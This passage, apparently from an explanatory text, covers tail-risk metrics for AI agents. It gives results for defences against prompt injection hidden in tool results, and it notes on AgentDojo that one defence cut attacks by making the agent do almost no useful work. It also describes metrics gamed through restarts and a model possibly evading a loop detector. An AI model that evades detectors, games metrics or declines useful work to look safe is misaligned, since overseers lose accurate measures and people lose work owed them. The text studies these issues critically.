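| Attack hidden in a tool's results | 49% | 47% | 30% |

A limit on average risk therefore worked no better than no defence. This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice between mean and tail matters in practice. Without attacks, the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The method used 2.34 times as much computing, mostly for the extra samples, and many attacks still succeeded. Because every step uses part of the budget, the method might also stop a runaway loop, but the experiments did not test loops that arise without an attack.

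### Gaming the measure and doing nothing

Developers can improve a tail metric without making the agent safer. In the earlier log of 1,000 runs, the expected shortfall of the worst 1% was $509, mostly because of one $5,000 loop. If the developer restarted the agent each time it spent $50, the same loop would appear as 100 separate runs, and the expected shortfall would fall to $50 even though the total bill would be the same. Counting costs per task, including all restarts, prevents this.

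A model may also learn to evade a detector. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that eventually broke each of its loops, and the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57% to 6%. The step count was needed to tell whether the model had stopped looping or was only changing its inputs slightly each time. Steps per task fell from 15 to fewer than five, and the success rate did not drop, so most of the improvement seems real.

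A tail metric needs a measure of useful work beside it, because an agent that does nothing would look safest on a measure of harm alone. On AgentDojo, another test of attacks, one rival to Pan and colleagues' method reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 48% to 5%, but it also reduced the agent's score for useful work from 57% to 10%. Pan and colleagues' method allowed 4% of attacks and scored 63% for useful work. A tester who measured only harm would have rated the two defences almost equal.

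### Harm and mere underperformance

To weigh harm against useful work, a tester has to decide where harm begins. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning compares an agent with the best possible one, which treats a missed opportunity and a disaster as the same kind of shortfall. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two other points of comparison. The baseline value B is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value O is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the game Minecraft, for example, this could mean replacing a city that a player has built with random blocks. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

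V ≤ η × O + (1 − η) × B.

Suppose a shop would earn $100,000 this year without an agent, and O is zero. An agent that raises earnings to $110,000 when a better one would have raised them to $130,000 is underperforming but does no harm. An agent that breaks a $100 vase and achieves nothing else does harm, but moves the shop only a thousandth of the way to O. An agent that cuts earnings to $10,000 has removed 90% of what the shop would otherwise have earned, so η is 0.9.

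This definition distinguishes harm from disappointment, but V is an expected value, so it can also hide rare disasters. An agent that earns the shop $110,000 in 99% of cases and ruins it in the other 1% has an expected value of $108,900. That is above the baseline, so the definition does not count the agent's performance as harmful. To find the ruinous cases, an operator would have to apply the same scale to individual runs. The orthogonal value is also hard to calculate for a real business, although the baseline is often easy to estimate from how the work went before the agent arrived.

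Comparing single runs with the baseline also shows when doing nothing is safe. An agent that never starts a task leaves people where they would have been without it, but a driverless taxi that stops in the middle of an intersection leaves them worse off because it blocks a road that would otherwise be clear.
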